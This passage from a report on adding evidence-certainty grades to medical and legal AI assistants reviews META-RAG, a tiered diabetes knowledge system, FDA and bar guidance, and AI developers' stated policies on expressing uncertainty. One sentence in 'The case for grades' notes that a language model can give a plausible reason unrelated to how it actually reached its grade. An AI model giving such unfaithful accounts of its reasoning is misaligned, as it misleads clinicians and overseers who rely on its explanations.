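Users may also merge the fields. Someone who sees "very low" next to "95%" could average them into "fairly sure", which matches neither judgment. No published experiment seems to have tested whether doctors or lawyers can use such a display properly, so its main advantage over a single grade is still theoretical.

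### What developers have built

#### Ranking studies by quality

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, describe a system that chooses studies by quality as well as relevance before a language model answers. For each question it retrieves 15 articles from more than four million in PubMed, a database of medical research, and processes them in three steps:

- It scores each article from 1 to 7 for its type of publication, adds up to a point for being recent, and has a language model judge the methods.
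- A language model marks each article as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to each possible answer. The system then drops articles that add too much disagreement, unless their reliability scores are high enough.
- It compares the patients, treatments and outcomes in each article with those in the question. The ranking score is the reliability score squared, multiplied by this measure of fit.

Because the formula squares reliability, a reliable study of rather different patients can outrank a weaker study of similar ones. In an invented example, a study with a reliability of 8 and a fit of 0.5 scores 32 (8² × 0.5), while one with a reliability of 5 and a fit of 1 scores 25 (5² × 1).

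The open model Qwen-2.5 32B answered 62.1% of 5,000 medical exam questions correctly with no articles, 60.3% with articles picked at random from the search results, and 64.3% with META-RAG. Ordinary retrieval apparently made the answers slightly worse, and ranking articles by quality made them slightly better. In a test on 300 questions, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 34.7% when Sun and colleagues removed the comparison with the patient. Removing either of the other steps caused a smaller drop, but 300 questions are too few to be sure which step matters most. The models were also small and are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger model might not benefit.

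META-RAG doesn't produce a certainty grade. If a developer added one after the second step, which removes dissenting studies, the rating wouldn't drop a level for inconsistency as it should. That step also gives each trial one vote, whether it has 100 patients or 10,000.

#### Sorting facts into tiers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, complain that systems check facts when they build a medical database and then ignore the results when they answer questions. They used language models to turn Chinese diabetes guidelines into short statements, such as "patients with hyperuricemia: use diuretics with caution". Each statement gets a score:

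score = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × support

support = 0.3 × model agreement + 0.2 × frequency + 0.5 × human review

Structure measures whether the statement has a valid form. Model agreement is the share of three models that extracted the statement, and frequency reflects how many passages contain it. Human review counts as 1 if a person accepted the statement and 0.5 if nobody has checked it. Statements scoring at least 0.85 are "core", those from 0.70 up to 0.85 are "extended", and the rest are "exploratory". The answering model is prompted to rely mainly on core statements and not to present exploratory ones as definite conclusions.

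This scale grades how reliably the software extracted a statement from the guideline, not how certain the evidence is. Suppose someone applied it to the sepsis guideline. All three models extract "give antibiotics within the hour for septic shock" from one passage, and a reviewer accepts it. With a perfect structure score and the formula's frequency score of 0.36 for a single passage, the total is 0.91, so the statement is core. If only one model extracts "do not use starches" and nobody reviews it, that statement gets 0.59 and is exploratory. Yet the panel rates the evidence for the antibiotic target very low and the evidence against starches high. A user who mistook the tiers for GRADE levels would think the antibiotic target had the stronger evidence.

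The whole system gave better answers than the same model without retrieval. On 301 questions, the share of answers that left out required information fell from 16.3% to 5.3%, and the share that contradicted the guideline fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. Two clinicians who didn't know which system had written each answer rated overall quality at 4.68 out of 5, up from 4.21. But the database contained the needed facts for all 301 questions, which real users can't count on.

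The tiers themselves may have contributed little. Contradictions fell from 4.7% to 2.7% when tier instructions were added to a system that already ranked statements by score, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues also found that 57 of 859 extraction errors turned advice for particular patients into advice for everyone, the same mistake as applying the one-hour target to all suspected sepsis.

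#### Commercial products

Commercial products already display some parts of a certainty grading system. OpenEvidence gives clinicians the references behind an answer. UpToDate, a clinical reference work, labels many of its recommendations with a number (1 or 2) for the strength of the advice and a letter (A, B or C) for the quality of the evidence. Westlaw and Lexis put citator flags beside cases. These features can help a user check an answer, but none of them shows how often the product's AI is right.

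### Rules and guidance

#### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains them. Broadly, the software must not analyse images or signals, must work from accepted medical information, and must support a professional's judgment without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

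The last criterion is the closest the FDA comes to asking for grades. The agency recommends that developers identify guidelines by date or version, describe the quality of the studies, and point out missing information about the patient. In one example, software that ranks cancer drugs qualifies partly because it briefly summarizes the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the researchers randomized them. In a similar example, software that ranks depression treatments fails because doctors can't see the full study reports or which studies best match the patient.

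A grade of "moderate certainty" on its own would leave the same gaps. Giving the grade with its reasons, the studies behind it and a note on how well those studies fit the patient would cover much of what the FDA recommends. The agency also warns developers about information overload and suggests putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available. A short grade that expands into a longer explanation would fit that advice.

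Grades can't make up for a lack of time to review an answer. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent review criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language under which such software automatically failed a different criterion, but added time pressure to the discussion of independent review. An assistant intended for choosing antibiotics within the hour would therefore probably count as a device, however well it graded the evidence. Software that gives recommendations to patients also meets the definition of a device.

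#### Lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. It requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task, and they may not rely on the tool alone to advise clients.

One of the opinion's examples fits measured success rates well, though the opinion doesn't call for certainty grades. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to read every remaining contract. By that reasoning, a well-tested 95% success rate on a task could justify lighter checking of routine work. It could hardly justify filing a brief without reading the cases, because lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they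 tell a court.

#### AI developers

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, an assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. By default, it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. A medical company could therefore request numbers, but a patient using ChatGPT wouldn't normally get them without asking.

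The same document ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This order is sensible for model confidence but doesn't quite fit evidence grades, because an assistant can be completely confident when it says "The panel rates this evidence very low," even though the sentence sounds like a hedge. A developer who trained a model to hedge less would have to make sure it still reported when evidence was weak.

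OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The models don't always meet these goals. GPT-6 Sol, tested a month later, was still highly confident in most of its wrong exam answers.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when its view is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Repeating a panel's rating could conflict with this if Claude thinks the panel is wrong. But the document also lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, as long as the context makes this clear. In the same way, Claude could report a panel's rating without endorsing it, provided the user can tell whose rating it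 is. Models have graded evidence badly so far, so users should be wary when an assistant overrules a panel.

Anthropic also points out that someone with a difficult diagnosis may not want to know how likely a treatment is to succeed, and that Claude may have to find out gently what they do want to know. Showing a grade on every answer would take away their choice about what to be told.

### The case for grades

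Supporters can argue that GRADE gives assistants a vocabulary many professionals already know. A doctor who sees "low certainty" in a guideline and in an assistant's answer should be able to read both the same way. But other bodies, such as the American Heart Association, use similar words differently. Naming the scale would prevent most of the confusion, though it wouldn't help a patient who has never heard of GRADE.

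A written procedure also lets other people find mistakes. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues made transparency one of their principles for GRADErater, and the cholera review shows why it is valuable. The reviewers recorded their reasons, and without them readers could not see that the ratings for Shanchol and Dukoral are hard to reconcile. An assistant that wrote "good evidence" for both would have hidden the problem.

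A language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its grade. This is a good argument against free-form explanations, but a weaker one against systems like MetaRigor, in which code applies many of the rules and anyone can repeat the calculation. Users may not read the reasons, or may trust an answer more just because its explanation is long, as happened in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which is another reason to keep the details one click away.

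Grades also show readers when evidence is weak. Experiments by Schneider and colleagues suggest that readers tend to assume the evidence is good when no grade is given. But a doctor might take a "very low" rating as a reason to delay a treatment that the panel firmly recommends, so the recommendation should appear next to the rating.

### The case against grades

#### False authority

A familiar label can make software look more reliable than it is. The FDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. A wrong "high certainty" label could encourage the first mistake, and a wrong "low certainty" label could encourage the second.

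But answers without grades also mislead people. Suppose 77 of 100 answers rest on evidence of low or very low certainty, the share Wu and colleagues' GRADE raters found, and readers assume ungraded evidence is good. They would overrate the evidence behind those 77 answers. If software could sort weak evidence from good with 80% accuracy (an invented figure), readers who believed it would overrate the evidence behind about 15 answers and underrate it for about 5. An imperfect grade could therefore do much more good than harm. Grades would compare less favourably if doctors are already sceptical of ungraded answers, or if a grade makes them stop checking.

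#### Cost

Guyatt thinks software for rating certainty will need "major human input", and that would be expensive at the scale of a popular assistant. In the GUIDE tests, experts spent about five minutes reviewing the AI's work on each question. Clinicians sent OpenEvidence 270 million queries in two and a half years. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 22.5 million hours, which is the work of about 4,500 people employed full time for that whole period.

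Many doctors ask the same questions, so a developer could have experts grade the evidence for the common answers once, update those grades when new trials appear, and use published ratings where they exist. Answers to rare questions would have no expert-checked grade, which is acceptable if the assistant discloses it.

#### One patient, one case

A GRADE rating describes evidence about groups, but the doctor is treating one patient, who may be older or sicker than the people in the trials. To address this, the FDA recommends that software show what is known and unknown about the individual. GRADE's indirectness domain covers part of the problem, but a published rating can't account for a patient the panel never considered. An assistant could list how the patient differs from the trial participants next to the rating, which seems better than silently adjusting the grade or presenting it as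 if it fit.

The objection is harder to answer in law, where a single grade would hide whether an authority fits the jurisdiction, court and period. Tax lawyers do grade their conclusions, but their opinion levels are tied to penalty rules that other fields don't have.

Lawyers, unlike doctors, can also change the answer by arguing. They can persuade a judge that *Heppner* was wrong, as the Texas Business Court's rejection of its reasoning shows. If an assistant had labeled the argument for protection "low" after *Heppner*, a cautious lawyer might have given up on a good point. But clients still need to know their chances before they pay for the argument. An assistant can help by listing the authorities on each side and how closely their facts match the client's, and the lawyer can judge how persuasive a new argument would be.
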